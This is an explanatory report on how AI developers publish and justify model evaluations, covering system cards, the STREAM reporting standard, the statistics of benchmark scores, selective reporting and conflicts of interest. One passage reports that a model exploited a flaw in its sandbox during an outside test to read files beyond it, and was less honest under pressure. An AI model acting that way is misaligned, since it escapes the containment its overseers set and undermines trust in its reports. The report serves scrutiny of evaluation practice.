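# What AI developers disclose about their model evaluations, the limits of those evaluations and their conflicts of interest

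## What do AI developers publish about their tests, and who relies on it?

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does under its safeguards. The companies that build the most capable models run most of these tests themselves and publish a selection of the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outsiders who want to judge such a model usually have to start from documents its maker wrote.

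### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score like this means little if the test questions or answers were in the model's training data, which is called contamination. One defence is a held-out set of test items that the developer never receives, which someone else can use to check its results.

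Dangerous-capability tests look for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm or would make the model hard to control. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Tests of behaviour and safeguards examine what a model does when it could do otherwise, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, stays within its instructions or gives way to a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round its safety training). To interpret the results, a reader has to know which protections were switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company ran its tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, so those scores apply to the model alone and not to the product customers use.

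The same test can belong to more than one kind. Anthropic reports its results on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, in the cyber risk section of its card. OpenAI listed its ExploitBench score of 100% among the headline achievements in the Astra announcement.

### From a two-page card to two hundred pages

The model card is the oldest of these documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release every trained model with a record of one or two pages. They had in mind commercial face recognition systems, which made far more errors on darker-skinned women. These errors were discovered only after the systems were in use. The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations,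 and caveats. Above all, they wanted developers to report results for each group and combination of groups, because a good average can hide poor performance on some of them. They included example cards for a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments.

A model card describes one model, while a system card describes the whole system a user encounters, which may include several models, filters, access rules and monitoring. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, traces the idea to Meta's system cards of February 2022. Meta described whole systems because the same image classifier can remove harmful posts in one and rank a feed in another. OpenAI similarly told the agency that a system's effects depend partly on its use policies, access controls and monitoring.

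Many developers cited the 2018 proposal as their template but filled it in very differently. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, as NTIA noted, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld even the model's size.

The name of a release document is now a poor guide to what it contains. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, and these cover the model and its safeguards together. Google still uses the older name, model card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of "essential information". Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its dangerous-capability tests in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards. The documents also vary in length. In April 2025 Fortune reported that Google's card for Gemini 2.5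 Pro had been criticised as meagre, and found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as short. It also noted that OpenAI was releasing no safety report for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI did not consider it a frontier model. Anthropic's card of September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages.

Three other kinds of document accompany the cards. The first is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework sets the thresholds, and the card reports the company's judgement on whether a particular model has crossed them.

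A risk report is a longer argument, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report covers all of Anthropic's models as of a given date. In each new system card, Anthropic explains whether the latest model changes the assessment.

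The launch announcement is the shortest of these documents and the most directly aimed at buyers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with engineering and scientific feats, speed and price. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it gave the result of its alignment assessment in a few sentences and referred readers to the system card for the rest.

### Inside one system card

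The September card covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. The card opens with a summary and a short introduction, followed by about 30 pages on the catastrophic risks named in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The next chapters cover cyber capabilities, harmful requests and the model's safety when it acts as an agent. The longest chapter, at nearly 50 pages, is about alignment. It is followed by a chapter on the model's own possible welfare and then 40 pages of capability results. Much of this does not obviously fit under the nine headings of 2018.

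Along with good news, the summary includes bad news that a pure advertisement would leave out. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also reported that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that during an outside partner's test the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside. However, the judgement that AI is not yet dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research rests partly on internal measurements, many of which the company removed from the public risk report as sensitive.

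Anthropic generally takes its results for rival models from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, so a comparison table in one of its cards may mix tests that different companies ran in different ways. Developers can also revise a card after publishing it, so a quotation may not match the current version. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication because several figures carried the wrong model's name. OpenAI revised its scores on a health benchmark in the Astra card 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

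### From a test to a public claim

One biology test in the September card shows how a result travels, and where the developer makes choices that outsiders cannot see.

Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos 5.1 had reached its CB-2 threshold, at which a model could replace the scarce experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so the company used proxies. One was a task from the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed laboratory measurement. It must predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. The firm has given the same task to 57 skilled people since 2018. Anthropic describes success on it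 as a necessary but insufficient sign of the ability to design new biological sequences. Outsiders cannot tell which other proxies the company considered and dropped.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. It includes the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and eight attempts. The human participants had two to three hours. In a second version, Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, so the first set-up had not brought out its full ability. Readers can see both budgets, but not how Anthropic chose them or what a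 larger one would have produced.

Dyno scored the output on the rank correlation between the predicted and true values, and on the true value of the best new sequence. Anthropic had set two thresholds for each score: a mean above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and a mean above the best human. The model passed the first threshold on both scores. On prediction, one of its attempts beat the best human, and Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the US labour market. The accompanying chart omits individual runs that fell below the human median, which is another choice about what readers see. The omission is probably harmless, because the best runs matter more than the worst in a test for danger.

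The company then had to interpret the result. Mythos 5.1 had matched the best people on the proxy, but this did not put it over the threshold. Anthropic weighed the score against reports from experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. The experts found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and some errors of scale by a factor of ten or more. They had generally used an earlier version without refusal training. Anthropic suspects that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the final one, and says this "modestly" lowers its confidence. When the next model came out in November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it fell short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

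The release decision followed loosely from that judgement. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and kept the extra restrictions it had placed on Mythos 5 even though it judged both models to be below CB-2. Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release either. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability and released it with stronger protections.

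In the summary of its card, Anthropic covers the whole exercise in part of one sentence, stating that the model falls short of CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". Announcements give even less detail. OpenAI told customers that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for an earlier model without its production safeguards. Six days after launch, OpenAI added in the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

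Selective reporting is possible at every stage of this path. It means publishing some results, settings or model versions and leaving out others in a way that flatters the model. One check is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its claims. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, assessed Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. It disclosed that it had drafted the summary for the system card, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR had approved the final version. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. It may publish a redaction statement, a note on whether the developer removed material and whether the conclusions depend on that material.

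### Who relies on the documents

Mitchell and colleagues expected seven kinds of reader, from software developers designing a product around a model to people harmed by one and seeking redress. Most of the decisions they listed are still relevant, such as a business choosing which model to buy and what to let it do. Large customers can test a model themselves, as some did with Fable 5 before its launch, but a school or a small hospital rarely has the staff. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) lists hospitals, schools and public agencies among the institutions that lack enough information about a model's risks or the changes between versions.

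There is some evidence that users respond to documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Downloading a free model is very different from a hospital's decision to buy one, so this is only weak evidence about larger customers.

Regulators use the documents as a starting point for investigation and, increasingly, as evidence of compliance. Anthropic ties its risk assessments to a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Laboratories copy rivals' scores into their own tables and use them to decide what to train next. Independent researchers look for trends in risk across models and years, but OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not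 comparable with the newest ones because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. The 2018 list did not include investors, but a top benchmark score gives them one of the few public signs of whether a laboratory is ahead of its competitors.

All these readers rely on results that may be affected by a conflict of interest, which is a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias how someone designs, runs, interprets or reports a test. A conflict can exist without any dishonesty, and outside testers can have one too, for example when a developer pays them. The developer's own conflict is the clearest. It knows the most about the model, since it holds the unreleased versions, the logs and the discarded runs, but it also gains the most from a favourable result, in sales, investment and freedom to release. Which result is favourable depends on the test. The company benefits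 from drawing out the model's full ability on a capability benchmark, but a high score on a dangerous-capability test can mean expensive safeguards or a delay, so there it would benefit from trying less hard. The 2018 model card proposal mentions the problem only briefly. It puts the developer's name first on the card, partly so that readers can infer "potential conflicts of interest".

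## What must a report contain for an outsider to interpret an evaluation result?

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 62% on a biology test of 200 questions. An outsider who knows only this cannot tell whether the questions were hard, whether the safeguards were on, how many tries the model had, who marked the answers, or what score would have worried the company. Any of these details could change whether the result is reassuring or alarming.

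*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that developers should disclose about an evaluation of a model's chemical or biological capabilities. The name, introduced in August 2025, is short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. A model report here means any document that presents several evaluations of one model, including system cards.

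### How STREAM works

The 28 criteria fall into six categories. Three criteria concern the test's relevance to a threat, nine its construction and grading, three elicitation, three the model's scores, five the baseline for comparison and five the interpretation of the results. Some are alternatives, because a test with human graders needs different disclosures from one with an automated grader. With a human baseline, 23 criteria apply to a test with human graders and 20 to a multiple-choice test.

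Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. For the criterion on model versions, the developer must at least say which versions it tested, whether any of them was identical to the released model, and whether each had its full safeguards. If it tested only earlier or altered versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how their capabilities differ from those of the released model, which can be a brief description in words. A report earns one point if it meets the minimum and all or most of the further requirement, half a point if it meets the minimum but leaves important gaps in the rest, and nothing if it falls short of the minimum.

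Graders score every chemical or biological test in a report separately, except on interpretation, where one discussion can cover all the tests. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion, but they kept a half-point score to reward honest but incomplete efforts.

All the required information must be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. A developer may omit hazardous details without losing points if it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them in the report.

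STREAM's team began with chemical and biological tests because national security and law enforcement bodies have long studied this kind of misuse, and because there is more agreement about which capabilities would be dangerous than in most other areas. The team also had limited time. It expects most of the criteria to apply to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement too. The first version covers only benchmarks, with preliminary advice on uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help so that researchers can measure the difference. NIST, the US standards agency, has since announced draft advice on these studies in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) (SI stands for superintelligence) and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

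STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a company could get full marks for fully describing a worthless test. The 23 experts who commented on drafts of the standard included people from AI developers, and the team changed or dropped criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive to publish. The criteria therefore reflect what developers can be expected to disclose as well as what readers would like to know.

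### What the test measures

A threat model describes who might cause what harm, and which of the AI system's abilities would help them. STREAM's sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science training, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Skilled laboratory work is a major barrier for that group, so a test of PhD-level troubleshooting advice is relevant. A state weapons programme already has people who can troubleshoot, so the same test would reveal little about how much a model could help it. If a developer concludes that biological risk is low without naming the threat, readers cannot tell which of these threats it has ruled out.

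At least one sample question with an answer helps readers judge whether the test measures the ability the developer claims. The developer may black out the dangerous parts, but it has to say whether the sample is typical. In one of STREAM's model answers, the sample question is at the 54th percentile of difficulty. Without that information, a developer could print its easiest question and lead readers to think the whole test is easy, which would make a low score look more reassuring than it should.

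A report should state the number of questions, which limits how precise the score can be. If the developer used only part of a longer test, the report should say how that part was chosen, since unusually hard or easy questions would shift the score. It should also describe the question format, because random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and the wording of the options can give away the answer. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted a laboratory benchmark called ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder. OpenAI reported the change, but a reader who missed it would have compared the score with published results on the easier version and underestimated the model.

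### Which model, under which conditions

Developers often test a model while they are still training it, and an early version may be weaker than the one they release. If refusal training is active, a low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean only that the model declined to answer, and someone with a good jailbreak could get much more out of it. STREAM therefore requires developers to say which safeguards were on and whether testers tried to get round them. For full credit, they must also describe how hard the testers tried. If refusals affected the result, the report should say roughly how many there were.

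The version of a model without safeguards doesn't always show the model's full ability. In OpenAI's system card for o1, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training that removes refusals may itself damage performance. Anthropic suspected something similar about the version of Mythos 5.1 that its biology experts used. The safest course is to test both versions and publish both scores.

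Outsiders also need to know the model's scaffold, tools and budget. STREAM requires developers to at least outline the prompts and say what tools and scaffold the model had. Full credit also requires the maximum time or number of tokens, the settings that control randomness in the output and, if possible, example prompts. Work that McCaslin and colleagues cite found that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, can raise benchmark performance enough to rival a much larger model. A failure on a small budget is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. On a capability benchmark, a developer can overstate its model's relative ability by giving it a large budget and comparing the result with a rival's score on a small one.

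Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union added some less obvious items in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automated grading. It tells them to report the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. It also tells them to record which company hosted the model, because some hosts compress a model to save money or limit how much text it can take in, and either can change its abilities.

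The guide also covers a mistake that readers can't detect from the final score. Evaluators usually try several prompts and settings before the final run. If they choose the ones that work best on the same questions they use for the final score, they inflate the result. The International Network recommends a separate set of questions for each stage and suggests, as a starting point, two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the test for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should also record the settings they discarded, so that others can judge whether the final choice was fair.

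### Who marked the answers, and what counts as a good score

Open-ended questions need a grader. If the graders are people, a report should say how many there were, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements. If the grader is automated, usually another language model, the report should name the model, give its instructions and say whether anyone checked its marks. Such graders can recognise answers from models in their own family and mark them more generously.

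In one of STREAM's model answers, three microbiologists re-mark a random tenth of the responses (192 of 1,920), and their marks correlate with the automated grader's at about 0.8. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the grader is too lenient or too strict. Passing wrong answers inflates the score, while failing right answers because they use unusual terms or units lowers it, which on a dangerous-capability test makes the model look safer than it is. Readers would learn more from the rate of each error than from a single measure of agreement.

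Even a correctly marked score of 62% means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is with people, but those called "experts" can range from graduate students to veterans of biological defence. STREAM requires a report to state the number of participants, their fields and experience, their average score, the time they were allowed and the resources they could use. For full credit, the report must also state how the developer recruited and motivated them and how much time they actually spent. Tired or badly paid volunteers produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more capable than it is and, in a safety assessment, overstates the risk.

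A developer that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. An earlier model is the obvious choice, but using one allows what McCaslin and colleagues call ratcheting. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, every comparison looks unremarkable even as the models' capabilities become dangerous.

### Is 62% better than 58%?

Now put the 62% beside a rival model's 58% on the same 200 questions. These questions are a sample of all the similar ones that someone could have asked, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how far a score typically moves from sample to sample. For a proportion p on n independent questions, it is

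√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.62 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/200) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The rival's is 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the first model's interval runs from about 55% to 69% and the rival's from about 51% to 65%.

If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.034² + 0.035²) = 0.049, or 4.9 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap itself. The gap's 95% interval runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the rival could easily be the better model. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about four times in ten. For the 95% interval around a 4-point gap to exclude zero, the test would need about 1,150 questions.

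The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations for this reason. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The formula above gives 76% to 90%. The institute's figures match Wilson's method, which is slightly different and works better for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%.

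The calculation for 62% and 58% was too pessimistic in one respect. Both models answered the same questions, and a question that defeats one model will often defeat the other. A paired analysis removes this shared difficulty by looking at the questions on which the models disagree. Suppose both succeeded on 114 questions and both failed on 74. Of the other 12, the first model alone got 10 right and the rival alone got 2. The scores are still 62% and 58%. If b and c are the numbers that only one of the models got right, the standard error of the gap is

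√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

which here is √(12 − 64/200)/200 = 0.017. The gap is now 2.3 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 7.35 points. The first model probably is better, even though the two models' separate intervals overlap widely. But suppose the models disagreed on 60 questions, with 34 going to the first and 26 to the rival. The scores would be the same again, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and the gap would be back within the noise.

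This calculation requires the results for each question, or at least the number of disagreements, not just two percentages. A developer could publish the number of disagreements without revealing any of the questions.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend more elaborate statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in a score. NIST, which published the work, illustrated the approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

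If an evaluator follows the advice to keep most of a 200-question test for tuning, about 50 questions remain for the final score, and the margin of error around a score of 62% grows from 7 percentage points to 13. A confidence interval does not correct for a test that measures the wrong thing, or for a model that saw the answers in training.

### One attempt or eight

If a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task, the probability that it fails eight independent attempts in a row is 0.7⁸ = 0.058. Its probability of succeeding at least once is therefore about 94%, a measure researchers call pass@8. A developer could truthfully report either 30% or 94% for the same model on the same test.

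The single-attempt success rate is what an ordinary user can expect. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) suits an attacker who can keep trying and can recognise success, such as a hacker who sees at once whether an exploit has worked. A novice with eight protocols for growing a pathogen may not know which one is right, so pass@8 exaggerates how much the model helps them.

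Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, and often from the same prompt. The 30% is also usually an average over tasks of very different difficulty. In an extreme case, the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so eight attempts still give 30%. If it succeeds half the time on half the tasks and a tenth of the time on the others, the average is again 30%, but eight attempts give 78%. Testers can't get above 94% by repeating the attempt under the same conditions, but they may get closer to it or pass it if they vary the prompts or let the model learn from its failures. An outsider therefore can't work out pass@8 from the single-attempt rate, so the developer has to measure it and say how many attempts it allowed.

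Repeated attempts also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of failed answers and its errors are independent, a model that never succeeds would score about 2% with one attempt and about 15% with eight (1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.149).

For a company that wants to hand work over to a model, the more relevant figure may be how often the model succeeds on every one of several attempts. A model that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts gets through eight in a row only 43% of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST the researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents, which they considered directly relevant to its guidance on benchmarks.

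STREAM lets developers choose which summary statistic to report but asks them to explain the choice. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases, because one dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones. Developers also have to give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. They have to report results under other important conditions, such as with and without tools, or say that they tested no others. Otherwise, a developer could try several set-ups and publish only the most convenient result.

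### What score would have changed the decision

After the biology assessment of Mythos 5.2, Zvi Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have put the model over Anthropic's threshold. STREAM would require developers to say, for each test, whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, they must also give the score that would count as such evidence and say whether they chose it before or after running the test.

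Many tests give strong evidence only when the result falls on one side of a threshold. In STREAM's sample text, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% proves much less and leads to further testing. So the 62% in the example would remove one reason for thinking the model safe, without showing that it is dangerous. Readers can't tell this if the developer reports the score without the threshold.

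Developers must also say what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion. For full credit, they must say whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. In the sample text, a company gives the British and American government institutes a list of five conditions before testing, any three of which would raise the model's risk level. This makes it much harder to change the criteria after an unwelcome score. A company may still change its mind for good reasons, but it has to do so openly.

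The French national institute for AI evaluation similarly advises evaluators who are short of time or money to start by working out which decision their test will inform and which results would change the next step. The UK AI Security Institute reports this advice in its post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The remaining criteria on interpretation concern how the company reached its judgement. The report should say how much weight each piece of evidence carried, whether anyone seriously disagreed, and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A result that the team discussed for two weeks deserves more confidence than one it received the night before launch. The company should also predict how much better the model might perform as users find new techniques over the next three to six months, or over one to two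 years if it plans to release the weights.

### Other formats, and who asks about conflicts of interest

STREAM has no criterion on conflicts of interest. It does require developers to give the affiliations of human graders, and to explain their own role if they created a benchmark with an outside organisation. One of its example answers adds that the paid graders have no continuing conflicts, but a report could leave this out and still get full marks.

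*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test and draws on 25 earlier works and interviews with 10 experts. Evaluators who fill in an audit card justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. They also cover six topics: who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Under integrity, they disclose how the auditors were chosen, who paid them and what incentives they had. Existing reports covered integrity worst, with an average of 0.15 out of 2 across the 20 that Staufer and colleagues examined. For technical details, Staufer and colleagues mostly refer readers to specialised checklists, so an audit card largely complements STREAM.

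*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter, one-page card, arguing that developers in a hurry will not fill in long forms and that most users will not read them. The card appears wherever people download or use the model. It lists the languages and types of input and output that the developer tested, and gives the ability, metric and score for each benchmark. The scores should include one from a zero-shot prompt, which contains no worked examples, so that readers can compare models on equal terms. In the sample card for the open model OLMo 2, six of the nine capability benchmarks have no zero-shot score, and the format makes these gaps easy to spot. However, the card has no fields for the number of questions, the margin of error or the human baseline, so readers could not use it to tell whether a score of 62% is meaningfully better than one of 58%.

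*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) has a confusingly similar name but uses software to gather published results and fill in the cards automatically, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms that they must complete by hand. Each score comes with a path that shows exactly what it measures. For example, the path for GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH shows that it covers one part of a 500-question version of that benchmark. The software also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and conflicts between sources, and shows whether the developer or someone else reported the result. It can only collect published information, and nearly all the results in its collection lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

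The table shows how close each format or guide comes to asking about conflicts of interest.

| Source | What it covers | What evaluators disclose about their interests |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports | Affiliations of human graders; the developer's role in a jointly created benchmark |
| Staufer and colleagues (Audit Cards) | Audits of AI models in general | Selection of the auditors, their funding and their incentives |
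| Dhar and colleagues (EvalCards) | Benchmark scores at a model's release | No field for this |
| Reuel and colleagues (Evaluation Cards) | Published benchmark results | Whether the result comes from the developer, an outsider or both together |
| ISED (Canadian minimum list) | Evaluations of all kinds | Relationship with the developer or deployer, and any potential conflict |
| International Network | Automated tests by outside evaluators | No item on this |

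All six call for a clear statement of what the test measures and at least some account of how the evaluators ran it. STREAM, the Canadian list and the international guide also call for a measure of uncertainty. They differ most on what should happen after the test. STREAM has five criteria for interpreting results, while the International Network's guide doesn't cover interpretation. That guide builds on an American draft from January 2026, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which does have a section on analysing and reporting results. In July 2026 NIST released draft templates for the documents that developers publish about their AI systems. All this official guidance is voluntary.

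Only Audit Cards and the Canadian list explicitly include conflicts of interest. The Canadian institute's minimum list has five items: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and potential conflicts of interest. However, the summary at the top of the same post replaces the last item with advice on withholding sensitive details. The international guide leaves out conflicts of interest altogether. This is harder to understand, because the guide is written for outside evaluators, including some at private firms, and they are the people most likely to have a paying client with a stake in the result.

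The wording of the request also affects what an evaluator discloses. If asked a general question about its relationship with a developer, an evaluator could truthfully call itself an independent third party even if the developer paid for the work. Staufer and colleagues ask specifically about selection, funding and incentives, which are much harder questions to answer without revealing the payment.

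## How can the choice of benchmarks and scores mislead?

A developer can accurately describe every result it publishes and still mislead readers, because it also chooses which results to publish. It may leave out a benchmark because the test has become too easy, turned out to be faulty or doesn't suit the product. But outsiders often can't tell whether it left out a result for one of these reasons or to make its model look better.

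### Choosing tests after seeing the scores

The simplest way to mislead is to run many benchmarks and publish only the good results. Developers have many to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a test of software design, counted 26 coding benchmarks across 39 flagship model releases between October 2025 and October 2026.

Suppose two models are equally good, each of the 26 benchmarks is an independent coin toss between them, and a launch table has room for eight. Each developer has about a 98.6% chance of finding at least eight benchmarks that its model wins, so both could truthfully publish a table in which their own model wins every row. Real benchmark results aren't independent, because the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, and a developer with a clearly worse model would struggle to fill the table. But when two models are closely matched, winning every row means little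 unless readers know how many tests the developer ran.

Developers across a whole industry can leave out the same kind of test. In 24 of the 26 benchmarks, the score depends only on whether the code follows the instructions, which are assumed to be correct and complete. SLR-Eval instead tests whether models can find the flaws in real design proposals, and the best of 23 systems scored 0.447 out of 1. Buyers who rely on the usual tables could overestimate AI's engineering skill even if no developer hides a result.

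A missing score is harder to interpret than a low one because readers can't tell why the developer left it out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compares Indian models with the leading ones, but the developers of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models report no scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a mathematics test. These are the benchmarks on which the Indian models do best. Several leading models had already passed 90 on MMLU, which is a good reason to drop it, but a developer may also leave out a test for reasons of strategy, cost or positioning.

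### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all equally good, and measures each with a random error of standard deviation s. A single measurement has a 2.3% chance of landing more than 2s above the true level. With 27 measurements, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or 46%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of n measurements is expected to exceed the true level by

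s × ∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. This comes to 0.56s for two versions, 1.54s for ten, 2.0s for 27 and 2.25s for 50. A developer that publishes only the winning score therefore overstates its model by about 2s, even if it measured every version honestly. On a dangerous-capability test, publishing the lowest of 27 scores would understate the danger by the same amount.

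An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it's valid only if nobody picked the measurement for being high. With 27 equally good versions, the 95% interval around the highest score lies entirely above their true score about half the time.

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). It then converts the strengths into scores, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, ignoring ties.

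Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests directly from the site between January and March 2025, which let them identify unreleased models that companies were testing under false names. They counted 27 from Meta in March, just before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. The site published scores only for released models, so a company could test many versions and reveal one.

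The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The authors didn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could show that Meta had an opportunity to pick a version that scored well by chance, but not how much it gained. Their sample also happened to cover the period before a Meta launch, and other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times.

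"The Leaderboard Illusion" used a simulation to estimate how much a developer could raise its Chatbot Arena score by testing several versions of a model and keeping the best. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. In a real experiment, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

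Arena's *Our response* said the simulated gain was significantly overstated because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the twin models' confidence intervals overlap. Arena denied that its policy was secret, since it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and let any developer submit as many versions as the site had capacity for.

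The formula above explains most of the gap between these estimates. A gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a spread of about 5 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies about 27. The twins' scores had intervals of roughly 22 points either side, so s was about 11, and a gap of 17 points between identical models is ordinary noise, as Arena says. But a developer that can discard low scores benefits from this noise. With s at 11, the best of 27 identical models would, on average, score about 22 points too high.

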